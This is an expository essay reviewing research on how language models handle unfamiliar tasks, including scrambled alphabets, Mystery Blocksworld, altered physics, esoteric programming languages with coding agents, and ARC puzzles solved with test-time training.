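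So they gave GPT-4 a tool for running code and tested it on problems from an earlier critique by Damian Hodel and Jevin West. GPT-4 wrote its own programs to look up the letters' positions, although nothing in the prompt suggested doing so, and still had to work out the rule for itself. It did about as well as 196 human participants with the tool, and significantly worse without it. Of its remaining errors with the tool, 46% followed a simpler rule that also fitted the example, close to the 39% that Lewis and Mitchell had found for people.

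This is good evidence that a model can solve the altered problems without further training, but weaker evidence about why GPT-4 had failed, because the tool wasn't the only difference between the two conditions. The prompt without the tool told GPT-4 to give only the answer, whereas GPT-4 with the tool could reason at length first, and the researchers reran any problem it declined to answer until it answered. The extra reasoning might have raised the score even without code. The counting explanation also fits poorly with Lewis and Mitchell's finding that the models could usually name the next letter, at least in problems where the letters are one place apart.

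Part of the disagreement is about what to test. Lewis and Mitchell used short prompts with no room for written reasoning because the original claim was about what GPT-3 could do without help. But a test of whether a model can handle unfamiliar tasks should let it write out steps that people can do in their heads.

### The scrambled alphabet in 2026

Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, ran the same benchmark on five newer models, with 600 problems at each of two spacings:

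| Model | Letters one place apart | Letters two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 (Moonshot AI) | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu AI) | 58.7% | 29.5% |

The people in Webb and colleagues' study got 51.5% of the wider-spacing problems right. Four of the five models did better, and GPT-5.4 made hardly any mistakes. Long and colleagues mention no code tool in their set-up, which suggests that written reasoning is now enough. Even at low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 got 89% of the narrow-spacing problems right.

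The weaker models' errors clustered in a few kinds of problem. When the models had to repair a sequence containing one wrong letter at the wider spacing, Qwen3.8 got only 3% right and GLM-5.3 got 7%. DeepSeek's model did worst at sorting. Both tasks involve checking the order of a whole string, though Long and colleagues caution that the errors may not have a common cause.

All the problems use one scrambled alphabet, which Hodel and West published in 2023, so a 2026 model may have trained on it. Long and colleagues did not test other alphabets. This weakens the result as evidence about how models handle new tasks, but earlier exposure is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, since every model in the table could have seen the alphabet in training and their scores differed widely.

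### Mystery Blocksworld

Blocksworld is a classic planning puzzle in which a robot hand moves one block at a time to turn one arrangement of stacks into another. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues included it in PlanBench, a set of planning tests that they introduced in 2022. They also made a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, by replacing each term with an unrelated word. Picking up a block becomes "attacking" an object:

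| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pick up A | Attack A |
| What must be true first | A is clear, A is on the table, the hand is empty | Province A, planet A, harmony |
| What becomes true | The hand is holding A | Pain A |
| What stops being true | A is clear, A is on the table, the hand is empty | Province A, planet A, harmony |

The prompt gives all the rules in both versions, and replacing each word with its counterpart turns a correct plan for one version into a correct plan for the other. A conventional planning program solves both versions equally easily because it doesn't use the meanings of the names.

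Language models did much worse when the names were changed. GPT-4 solved about 35% of the ordinary problems without any examples and almost none of the disguised ones. In September 2024, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, by Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. The model solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It solved only about 24% of larger problems in the ordinary wording, with up to 20 blocks, so unfamiliar names were not its only difficulty.

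Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp repeated the comparison with a wider range of planning puzzles in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*. GPT-5 solved about as many of the ordinary versions as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 all did worse when the researchers disguised the names in the puzzles, but the drop was smaller than earlier studies had reported for older models. The three models are now more than a year old.

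GPT-4's failure on the disguised puzzles was good evidence for the sceptical view, since their logic was identical to that of the originals. Sceptics can't cite o1-preview in the same way, because it solved over half of the disguised puzzles with no known training on the new vocabulary. They can still argue that later models may have been trained on the disguised puzzle, which has been public since 2022, or that a model that reasons in writing may recognise Blocksworld behind the odd words, translate the problem back, and solve the familiar version. Translation would still be a useful response to new names, but it wouldn't help with a rule that has no familiar counterpart.

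### Physics in worlds with other laws

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, changed the laws and also left the models to discover them. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received ten to twelve everyday descriptions of events in each of three worlds:

- In the first, force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration (F = mv). A block moves at full speed the instant someone pulls it, and stops the instant they let go.
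- The second follows Aristotle's mechanics. Heavier things fall faster, and smoke rises because its natural place is above. The models' training data covered this theory mostly as an example of a mistake.
- In the third, called Decay World, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second, whether it is the swing of a spring or the temperature of a cup.

A model had to infer the rules, restate them precisely, predict what would happen in new situations, and then review its own work. Each stage took place in a fresh session that contained only the model's earlier answers. Zhang also banned standard physics terms such as "acceleration" and "energy". To pass, a run had to succeed at the first three stages, and in the first two worlds the rules also had to be well organised. Each model had five runs per world.

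The models passed 6 of 15 runs in the F = mv world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's and none in Decay World. These figures understate how much the models had worked out. In the F = mv world, GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five runs but failed three of them because its rules were poorly organised. Judged on physics alone, the three models would have passed 9 of 15 runs in that world. Most of the remaining failures were Gemini's, which reverted to the real law, F = ma, in four of its five runs.

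Marking in Aristotle's world was also strict. One Claude run lost marks for calling bodies "denser", which uses the banned concept of density, and for mentioning a modern result only to say that it would not rely on it. Other errors were more substantial. For example, one run predicted how a feather would fall in a vacuum, which Aristotle's physics holds to be impossible.

Decay World produced the most informative mistakes. In one observation, a spring's swing shrinks from 10 cm to 3.7 cm in 100 seconds, which fits the rule because 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times is about 0.37. The models made 60 numerical predictions about new situations. They always got the direction of change right, but they got the size wrong in 23 cases. The most common error was to treat energy as the quantity that decays and calculate everything else from it. A spring's energy depends on the square of its swing,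 so if the energy fell by 1% a second, the swing would still be about 6 cm after 100 seconds.

The score was zero partly because the marking was all-or-nothing. Each run contained four numerical predictions, and the models got 62% of these predictions right. If the errors were independent, only about 15% of runs would have had all four right (0.62⁴ ≈ 0.15), even before the other requirements were applied.

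With only five runs per model, the rankings could easily change in a repeat. The pattern of errors is more convincing. As the interference reading predicts, a model can state an unfamiliar law correctly and then use a familiar formula in the calculation. In at least two thirds of the runs that contained an error in the physics, the model's own review reported no such error.

### Scientific discoveries without their names

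The other 2026 test changed only names. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters had to pick which of two theories reinterprets existing knowledge, meaning that it makes the same predictions with less structure. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory, which relied on an undetectable aether.

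The model judged three historical episodes and two constructed ones, each twelve times with the original names and twelve times with neutral labels instead. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Episode | Original names | Neutral labels |
|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
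| Two constructed episodes | 83% | 25% |
| All five | 87% | 48% |

The paper concludes that the model behaved on these episodes as though it was recalling the answer instead of judging. Relativity seems to support this, because its characteristic formula makes it recognisable whatever the labels are. A third condition also removed the statistics on how well each theory fitted the data, but the overall score changed little (53%).

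That explanation fits the constructed episodes badly, because they have no history to recall and accuracy on them still fell by 58 percentage points. Their names must have helped in some other way, perhaps by showing what kind of thing each quantity was, and a person might use the same clues. The overall score of 48% combines perfect scores on relativity with an average of about 35% on the other four episodes, which is worse than guessing.

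The experiment had only five episodes, one small model and no human scores, so it can't support a general conclusion. It is most useful as a warning about stories of AI systems "rediscovering" famous results, since a model's success may depend on recognising the episode.

### Are the altered tasks harder for people?

A drop in a model's score is less remarkable if people's scores drop too. Wu and colleagues did not test people, but they suggest that people might do worse on the altered tasks under time pressure and could manage them with time to think and revise. That's plausible for base-9 addition, although most adults would probably make mistakes at first.

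In the letter-string studies, scrambling the alphabet barely affected people on simple problems, while widening the spacing between the letters made the problems significantly harder for both people and GPT-4. Lewis and Mitchell also gave people and GPT-4 a number puzzle, a three-by-three grid of digits with one missing, normally at the bottom right. When the researchers moved the gap elsewhere, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. Only the layout had changed, not the rules or the meaning of the symbols, and GPT-4 could identify where the gap was.

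People are just as sensitive to content in other tasks. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave people and several models the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The task is to choose the cards that must be turned over to check the rule. The correct answer is D and 7, but most people choose D and 3.

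The task is easier when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and each of the four cards shows a customer's drink or age. People and several of the models did better on realistic rules like this than on arbitrary ones. The large models generally did better than people overall. Since people also do worse on unfamiliar versions, a drop there doesn't by itself show that a system lacks abstract reasoning, unless it shows the same about people.

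### Misleading words and meaningless ones

The interference reading predicts that misleading words will do more harm in these tests than meaningless ones, because a meaningless word doesn't call up a wrong answer. The distance reading suggests the opposite, because random letters are less like the training text than any ordinary word is.

Results on planning tasks favour the distance reading. PlanBench also has a version of Mystery Blocksworld that uses random strings in place of words like "attack" and "harmony". o1-preview solved 37.3% of the problems in that version, compared with 52.8% when the words were real but unrelated to the task.

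In Lewis and Mitchell's simple letter problems, too, symbols harmed the models more than scrambled letters did. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because there were only 40 simple symbol problems and they covered two of the six problem types. In the number puzzle, replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to GPT-4 (79%, compared with 81%). Those puzzles need only a judgment of which items are the same, whereas the letter problems need a memory for an arbitrary order. (The researchers left out the puzzles in which digits count up or down, since symbols have no natural order.)

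In logic tasks, an invalid argument is more likely to mislead when its conclusion is believable than when it is meaningless. Suppose that all students read, and that some readers write essays. It doesn't follow that some students write essays, but the conclusion is believable and people often accept the argument. Lampinen and colleagues found that people and models were strongly biased towards accepting arguments with believable conclusions, but only slightly biased when the arguments used nonsense words. Wu and colleagues found a related bias in their logic task, where models were more often right when the correct verdict agreed with what they treated as true in the real world.

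The effect depends on how hard the task is. In a simpler test, Lampinen and colleagues asked what follows if puddles are bigger than seas. Both people and models did about as well with false or nonsense content as with believable content.

The results make more sense if we distinguish words that are merely unrelated from words that suggest a particular wrong answer. "Attack" is unrelated to picking up a block, but it doesn't suggest a specific wrong plan. Interference is strong when there is a specific wrong answer, as when a believable conclusion suggests the wrong verdict or the real laws of physics give a wrong number in Decay World. Random strings probably cause trouble because they are harder to keep track of over a long plan, much as GPT-5 lost track of words in the larger invented languages.

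Mystery Blocksworld is therefore a poor test of interference. A better test would swap the original names, so that "pick up" meant putting a block down and "put down" meant picking it up. If interference matters more than distance, models should do worse on that version than on one that uses random strings as names, even though all its words come from the original puzzle.

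## Unfamiliar programming languages

Programming languages allow a larger version of the Mystery Blocksworld test. A programmer can express the same task in any general-purpose language, so researchers can keep a problem fixed, replace a familiar language with a strange one, and check the answers by computer. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) did this with 80 problems and five esoteric languages, which people invent as jokes or challenges and rarely use for practical work. In March 2026, the paper reported that leading models failed nearly all of the problems. By June, the best agent was solving 99.7% of the same problems in four of the languages, without any change to its weights.

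### Eighty problems in five languages

The problems are short exercises, such as adding two whole numbers, sorting a list or counting the primes up to a given number. They come in four levels of difficulty with 20 problems each, and a program must pass six tests to count as correct. GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 in both Python and JavaScript. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 missed one in each language.

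All five esoteric languages can express any computation that Python can, but they have little in common with it or with one another:

| Language | What a program consists of | Projects on GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary instructions with named variables | 684,596 |
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands that act on a row of cells | 2,028 |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 |
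| Befunge-98 | A grid of characters that the computer can follow in four directions | 86 |
| Unlambda | Functions applied to other functions, with no variables | 25 |
| Shakespeare | A play whose characters set one another's values in dialogue | 11 |

The last column shows how many projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, were tagged with each language in May 2026. Python has about 340 times as many as Brainfuck and over 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare. Sharma and Chopra use these counts as a stand-in for the amount of each language in the training data, which is secret. They point out that developers have no commercial reason to add languages like Brainfuck and Shakespeare in later stages of training.

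One model's first attempt at adding two numbers in Brainfuck used all eight of the language's commands:

```
,>,[<+>-]<.
```

The cells all start at zero, and the program begins at the first one.

| Commands | Effect |
|---|---|
| `,` | Read a character into the first cell |
| `>,` | Move one cell to the right and read another character |
| `[<+>-]` | Until the second cell is zero, repeat: move left, add 1, move right, subtract 1 |
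| `<.` | Move back to the first cell and print it as a character |

The loop adds the second cell to the first, but the answer is wrong. Given the input "5 7", the program reads the "5" and the space, adds their character codes (53 and 32), and prints character 85, the letter U. One of the tests is 100 + 200, for which a program that keeps the total in one cell gets 44, because a cell that passes 255 starts again from zero. A correct program has to convert characters to numbers, handle minus signs, several digits and totals above 255, and convert the result back to characters, all of which Python can do in one line.

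### What prompting achieved

Sharma and Chopra tried five ways of prompting five models, and always supplied documentation for the language:

- **Zero-shot:** the model receives the documentation and the problem.
- **Few-shot:** it also receives three solved problems.
- **Self-scaffolding:** it writes a program, sees the test results and error messages, and revises the program up to five times.
- **Textual self-scaffolding:** a separate critic also reads the results and gives advice in words.
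- **ReAct:** a planner describes the solution in general terms, an editor translates it into the esoteric language, and a critic reviews the failures.

GPT-5.4 got the highest score, solving 9 of the 80 problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98 with self-scaffolding. The best scores in the other languages were 6.2% in Brainfuck, 2.5% in Shakespeare, 1.2% in Unlambda and zero in Whitespace. No model solved any problem above the easiest level. Giving the models eight separate attempts at each problem barely helped.

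Sharma and Chopra report that the three solved problems raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points, though the scores in their table give an average of about 0.25. Neither gain is distinguishable from chance. In a workshop abstract for *EsoLang-Bench*, they conclude that in-context learning mainly activates what a model already knows instead of teaching it something new.

Examples had helped in an earlier test. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (Wang, Amjith and colleagues, 2025) covers four other obscure languages: Minipy, Pyth, Rhokell and 0815. With examples in the prompt, accuracy in Pyth rose from 16.7% to 30.8%. Wang and colleagues also had models write solutions, checked them by hand, and added them to later prompts as examples. The models could write some correct programs this way, but did far worse than in common languages.

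Sharma and Chopra attribute the difference to Pyth's origins in Python, which let examples connect it to a language the model handles well, whereas Brainfuck offers no such connection. This explanation fits the distance reading, but the two studies used different models and problems, so other differences could be responsible.

The 2026 study is also a weak test of whether examples help. The documentation in the zero-shot prompts already contained short sample programs, so the comparison measures only the effect of adding three more examples. An appendix lists those three for each language, and all of them come from the 80 test problems. If that list is right, a model given them could have scored 3.75% by copying, yet every model scored zero on Whitespace.

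The models probably scored zero on Whitespace because they kept adding visible text to their programs, such as an English introduction, rather than because they failed to learn from examples. They did this even when the prompt told them to produce only spaces, tabs and line breaks. The interpreter rejected every program that contained visible text.

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, by contrast, most programs were valid but many gave wrong answers. Sharma and Chopra attribute this difference to the amount of training data, arguing that models trained on very little of a language can't produce valid code, while models trained on somewhat more produce valid code that does the wrong thing. Their own counts don't fit this explanation well, because Befunge-98 has fewer projects on GitHub than Whitespace.

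### The same problems with an interpreter and files

In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (June 2026), Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave the problems to six agents but left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

Each agent worked through all 80 problems in a single session per language, starting with a short reference card. It could write files, run programs in ordinary languages such as Python, and test its esoteric programs on its own inputs any number of times. Its files remained available between problems. It could submit up to three answers to each problem, and the only feedback after each submission was how many of the six tests the program had passed.

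| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |
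| Best result from prompting alone | 0% | 2.5% | 11.2% | 6.2% | 5.0% |

GPT-5.4 missed one problem out of 320. When Sharma and colleagues repeated the sessions, no agent's score in any language varied by more than two problems. Everything the agents learned went into their prompts and files, so these results are strong evidence against the claim that models need further training to do well in unfamiliar languages.

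The results support another part of the sceptical view, that performance on familiar tasks is a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar ones. All six agents scored between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real problems in widely used Python projects, but their averages on the esoteric languages ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%. Kimi K2.5 beat GPT-5.4 mini on the Python test but scored only about a third as much on the esoteric languages.

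It is less clear how much of the improvement since March came from the tools. In the original version of the March study, Sharma and Chopra attributed exactly the same prompting scores to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking. The revised version names GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 instead. Different models are very unlikely to have produced identical tables, so the low scores may belong to the older models. (There is a similar doubt about Kimi's result in June, since an appendix gives the technical identifier of Kimi K2 Thinking.)

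The original version also included two agents that could run the programs they wrote. OpenAI's Codex solved 13.8% of the Brainfuck problems, and Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, solved 12.5%. These scores were about twice what prompting achieved, but far below the 80% that Opus 4.6 reached in June. Sonnet 4.6 had the same tools as Opus 4.6 in June but solved only 15%, so access to an interpreter was not enough for a high score.

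### Programs that write programs

The strongest agents used Python programs to generate nearly all of their Brainfuck, then ran it and corrected the Python when something went wrong. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming, and nothing in the prompt had suggested it.

Opus 4.6 switched to this method on the fourth problem, adding two numbers. It first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program by hand, which failed the tests. It then wrote a generator in Python, which produced a 24,500-character program that passed all six tests.

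A generator is useful because it keeps track of details that are easy to lose. Suppose the program is at cell 3 and next needs the number in cell 7. A model writing the code by hand has to track the current position and write exactly four `>` symbols, and one mistake puts every later step in the wrong cell. In Opus's Python library, `goto(7)` works out the difference, writes the four symbols and records the new position. Other functions use such steps to copy a number, test whether it is zero, or reserve cells for a new number.

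The generator also has to account correctly for how Brainfuck works. In a separate session with looser rules, Opus's first generator passed only two of the six tests for adding two numbers. Opus attributed the failures to numbers too large for one cell and to minus signs the generator didn't handle. It rewrote the generator to store each number as a sign and a row of decimal digits, which a program can add one column at a time, carrying where necessary. Later in that session, to find the least common multiple of two numbers, it combined its existing methods for multiplication and the greatest common divisor.

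To test whether generators were responsible for the high scores, Sharma and colleagues banned them and made the two strongest agents write Brainfuck directly. In other runs they allowed generators but specified which language the agents had to write them in:

| Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator in Python | 64 | 79 |
| Generator in JavaScript | 63 | 77 |
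| Generator in Rust | 55 | 79 |
| No generator | 27 | 29 |

Any of the three familiar languages worked, but when the agents had to write by hand, Opus lost more than half of its score and GPT-5.4 lost nearly two thirds. The ban may exaggerate the effect somewhat, because the researchers enforced it by taking away the agents' command line, which is also useful for other things, such as running many tests at once.

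On the project's website, Sharma and colleagues say that the ban barely affected Whitespace and Shakespeare because the agents could solve those problems without a generator. This makes sense for Shakespeare, whose programs consist of stylised English sentences. It is harder to accept for Whitespace because, according to the paper's appendix, Opus built an 84-line Whitespace generator before attempting the first problem and used it from then on.

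### Giving weaker agents advice or code

The weaker agents might have failed because they never thought of using a generator, or because they couldn't build one that worked. Sharma and colleagues tested this by giving three of them written advice based on Opus's successful session. The advice was to generate Brainfuck from Python, store numbers as rows of digits, and test with negative and very large numbers. In another condition, they added a small code library to the advice. The Brainfuck library contained general functions for managing cells, doing decimal arithmetic and printing numbers, but no solutions to the problems.

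| Problems solved, out of 80 | On their own | With advice | With advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice made almost no difference, so the weaker agents were not just missing the idea. With the library, Sonnet solved as many Brainfuck problems as Opus had solved alone. Haiku had the same functions but could not combine them into working programs.

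This resembles the Kalamang results, in which example sentences helped models more than grammatical explanations did. But the library also did multi-digit arithmetic for the agents, which is one of the main difficulties in Brainfuck. Sonnet's 64 therefore measures how well it could use somebody else's solution to that difficulty.

The improvement on Befunge-98 needs a different explanation. The library there held only a Python simulator for checking programs before submitting them. GPT-5.4 mini already had an interpreter that could do this, so it isn't obvious why the simulator would raise its score from 11 to 64. Perhaps a program that shows what each command does is more useful than a reference card, but the experiment didn't test that.

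Extra attempts did not make up for the lack of a good method. Sharma and colleagues allowed 3, 5, 15, 30 or unlimited test runs per problem. Opus solved more problems as the limit rose, while Haiku solved almost none at any limit. Opus solved the first 20 Befunge-98 problems using about half as many tokens as Sonnet, because once it had a reusable method, each further problem took less work.

### Did the agents learn the languages?

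The agents may have learned Brainfuck from a reference card and some practice, or they may have avoided learning it by turning every problem back into Python. Their scores collapsed when a ban forced them to work without a familiar language, which supports the second interpretation. A sceptic could reasonably argue that the agents did well only because they found a way to turn the unfamiliar tasks into ones like those in their training data.

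But nobody can write a working generator for a language without knowing what every command does, when a loop stops, and what happens when a cell passes 255. Using Python doesn't remove this requirement, and a generator based on a misunderstanding produces programs that fail, as Opus's first attempt did. Human programmers rely on the same method. Hardly anyone writes machine instructions by hand, because compilers generate them from more readable languages, and the people who write compilers need to understand the machine very well.

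The agents could also write a fair amount of Brainfuck directly. Under the ban, Opus solved 27 of the 80 problems and GPT-5.4 solved 29. Only 20 of the problems belong to the easiest level, so at least seven of Opus's solutions and nine of GPT-5.4's were to harder ones. In the March study, no model solved any problem above that level in any language. Most plausibly, the agents did learn the language, and used generators to apply what they had learned to programs too long to write reliably by hand.

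Turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one is a real form of generalisation. GPT-4 did this when it wrote code for the scrambled alphabet, and the recursive transformer did it with long arithmetic problems. Measuring semantic distance from the finished Brainfuck program alone would overlook how familiar the agents' individual steps were.

As with Mystery Blocksworld, though, translation works only when the unfamiliar task has a familiar counterpart. All 80 problems had one, since the models could already solve them in Python. Brainfuck's individual operations, such as adding one, moving to the next memory cell and repeating until zero, are also familiar, but the agents had to combine them in a new and very inconvenient way. The June study is therefore much stronger evidence about new notations and rules than about new concepts.

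### Rare languages and hard languages

Brainfuck's inventor wanted the smallest possible compiler, not a language that was convenient to use. The low scores in March may therefore reflect how hard these languages are to use rather than how far they are from the training data. Sharma and Chopra partly agree, describing the benchmark as hard by construction and the strange syntax as a more important cause than the shortage of training data.

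In an appendix, however, they argue that difficulty alone can't explain such low scores, because models have reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and improved on algorithms that had stood for decades. This argument is weak, because being good at one kind of difficult task doesn't guarantee being good at another. Olympiad problems reward insight, while Brainfuck requires writing thousands of symbols without a mistake.

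Sharma and Chopra also cite the models' high accuracy in Rust and other mainstream languages that are less common than Python. But people designed those languages for practical use, so this comparison can't separate the effects of rarity and difficulty either. They acknowledge that a proper test would need an invented language of matched complexity, with researchers controlling how much of it a model saw in training.

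A comparison with people would help, but the March study has none. One of the researchers wrote solutions to most of the problems using only the documentation and an interpreter, so those problems can be solved from the material the models received. But the researcher's conditions were closer to those of the June agents than to those of a model that has to write a whole program without running it.

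The June results favour the objection. GPT-5.4 solved 79 Brainfuck problems with a generator and 29 without one. It had the same weights in both tests, so its training data was equally far from Brainfuck. Nearly all of the 51 failures under the ban must therefore have come from the difficulty of writing the language by hand, or from the loss of the command line.

Rarity is also a poor predictor of which esoteric language is hardest for an agent. Brainfuck is by far the most common of the four, yet it produced some of the lowest scores. Five of the six agents did better in Shakespeare, which has about 180 times fewer projects on GitHub. All six did at least as well in Whitespace as in any of the other three. Distance from the training data may still explain part of the gap between Python and the esoteric languages as a group, but it can't explain the differences among them.

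Form, a language that physicists use to manipulate very long formulas, is a better test of how rarity affects models because nobody designed it to be difficult. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports how several recent models performed in Form without documentation. On two sets of problems that depend on idioms specific to Form, none of the models tested produced a valid program. On a third set, whose 32 tasks are closer to general symbolic programming, GLM-5.3 completed 46.9% and DeepSeek-V4 Flash completed 37.5%.

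These results show that a strong model can fail at a rare language, even a reasonably practical one, but not that it is unable to learn the language. The spelling of a command is arbitrary and can't be worked out by reasoning, so a person who had never seen Form would also fail without a manual. The better scores on the third set suggest that the models' training data included some Form, since they could hardly have guessed its syntax.

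Models may need manuals less when they can experiment. In *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees*, Cheang, Hulette and Kumar (2026) studied three little-known commercial languages for searching computer activity logs. They built an agent that works out a language's grammar, the formal rules for what counts as a valid program. The agent could succeed without documentation, but feedback from running code was crucial. They then used the grammars to prevent a language model from writing invalid programs, which significantly improved its performance on eight of ten real tasks. As with the Brainfuck agents, feedback achieved what the claim about similarity says requires further training.

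### Newer models

GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 are no longer among the strongest models, but they appear to be the newest with published scores on these problems. Newer agents have little room to improve on GPT-5.4's 99.7%. Testing newer models from a prompt alone, without an interpreter, would be more informative, because the March scores in that setting were low and doubts remain about which models produced them.

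Sharma and Chopra scheduled an update to the benchmark for 1 November 2026, with at least 40 new problems to be kept private, but no results from it seem to be public yet. The new problems matter because the original 80 and their tests have been freely available since the spring, so a later model could have trained on them. Such training can't explain the June results, because GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 both came out before the benchmark.

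## The ARC-AGI puzzles and training at test time

All 80 problems in the esoteric languages had a familiar counterpart in Python. François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to remove that kind of help. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples. ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, has since released two more versions and runs a yearly competition. Language models started near zero on each version, and the best now score above 95% on all three. Researchers disagree about how much of this rise comes from a better ability to handle new tasks and how much from practice at this kind of test.

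### Chollet's argument

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can increase a program's skill by writing their own knowledge of the task into it or training it on an enormous number of examples. A chess engine plays superbly but can't use any of that skill to learn another game. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had.

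Chollet also distinguished degrees of generalisation:

- A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game doesn't generalise at all, because it never meets a position its programmer hadn't covered.
- Local generalisation means handling new cases of a known task, such as new photographs of cats.
- Broad generalisation means coping with unforeseen situations across a wide category of tasks. One of Chollet's examples is a robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.
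- Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. People are the clearest example.

Chollet added the condition that a situation should be new to the system's developers as well as to the system, because developers who know what is coming can prepare the system for it.

The paper also gives a formula for how much generalisation a task demands:

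difficulty = (shortest program that turns the training solution into a test solution) / (shortest test solution)

The training solution is the simplest program that handles the training cases. If the shortest test solution takes 1,000 bits and adapting the training solution takes only 200, the difficulty is 0.2. A difficulty near 1 means the training solution hardly helps. Nobody can compute these lengths in general, so the puzzle designers have to rely on judgement.

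### One puzzle

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each consisting of an input and an output, and then an input without its output. The solver has to produce the missing output. The puzzles assume only basic ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. In one of the public puzzles, an example has this input, where Y is a yellow cell and a dot is a black one:

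```
Y . Y
. . .
. Y .
```

Its output is nine cells wide and nine high:

```
Y . Y . . . Y . Y
. . . . . . . . .
. Y . . . . . Y .
. . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . .
. . . Y . Y . . .
. . . . . . . . .
. . . . Y . . . .
```

Each yellow cell in the input becomes a small copy of the whole input, and each black cell becomes an empty block. A solver might first guess that each yellow cell becomes a solid three-by-three block, but that would give 27 yellow cells, and the output has only nine. The test input has six orange cells, so the answer contains six copies with six orange cells each, and all 81 cells have to be right.

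People find such puzzles fairly easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the 2025 competition, says that two people who took the hidden test of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every puzzle. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored only about 5% from a plain prompt.

### Training on a single puzzle

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) got much better results from a small model by training it during the test. Their paper, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*, describes a procedure that would treat the copying puzzle as follows:

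1. Before the test, fine-tune the model on other ARC-style puzzles, so that it knows the format.
2. Hide the output of one of the puzzle's own examples, and use that example as a practice question with the others as its examples. The copying puzzle has five examples, so this yields five practice questions.
3. Make variants by rotating or reflecting all the grids in a question, or by exchanging colours. The eight combinations of rotation and reflection turn five questions into 40, and changes of colour multiply them further.
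4. Briefly fine-tune a small set of extra weights on these variants.
5. Answer several transformed versions of the real question, undo the transformations, and submit the most common answers.
6. Discard the extra weights and start again with the next puzzle.

The variants are valid practice puzzles because a transformed puzzle still has a consistent rule. For example, if blocks fall to the bottom of the original grids, they fall to one side when the grids are rotated a quarter turn.

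With this method, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 53% of the public validation puzzles. Test-time training made models up to six times as accurate as the same models with only the earlier fine-tuning. Combined with a system that writes programs, the method reached 61.9%, about the average human score. The best score in the yearly competition rose from 33% to 55.5% in the same period, according to ARC Prize (2024), and the leading teams also trained at test time.

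These results supported the sceptical view when they appeared. Before test-time training, the models had the same examples in their prompts, which gave them enough information to solve the puzzles, but they couldn't use most of it until their weights changed.

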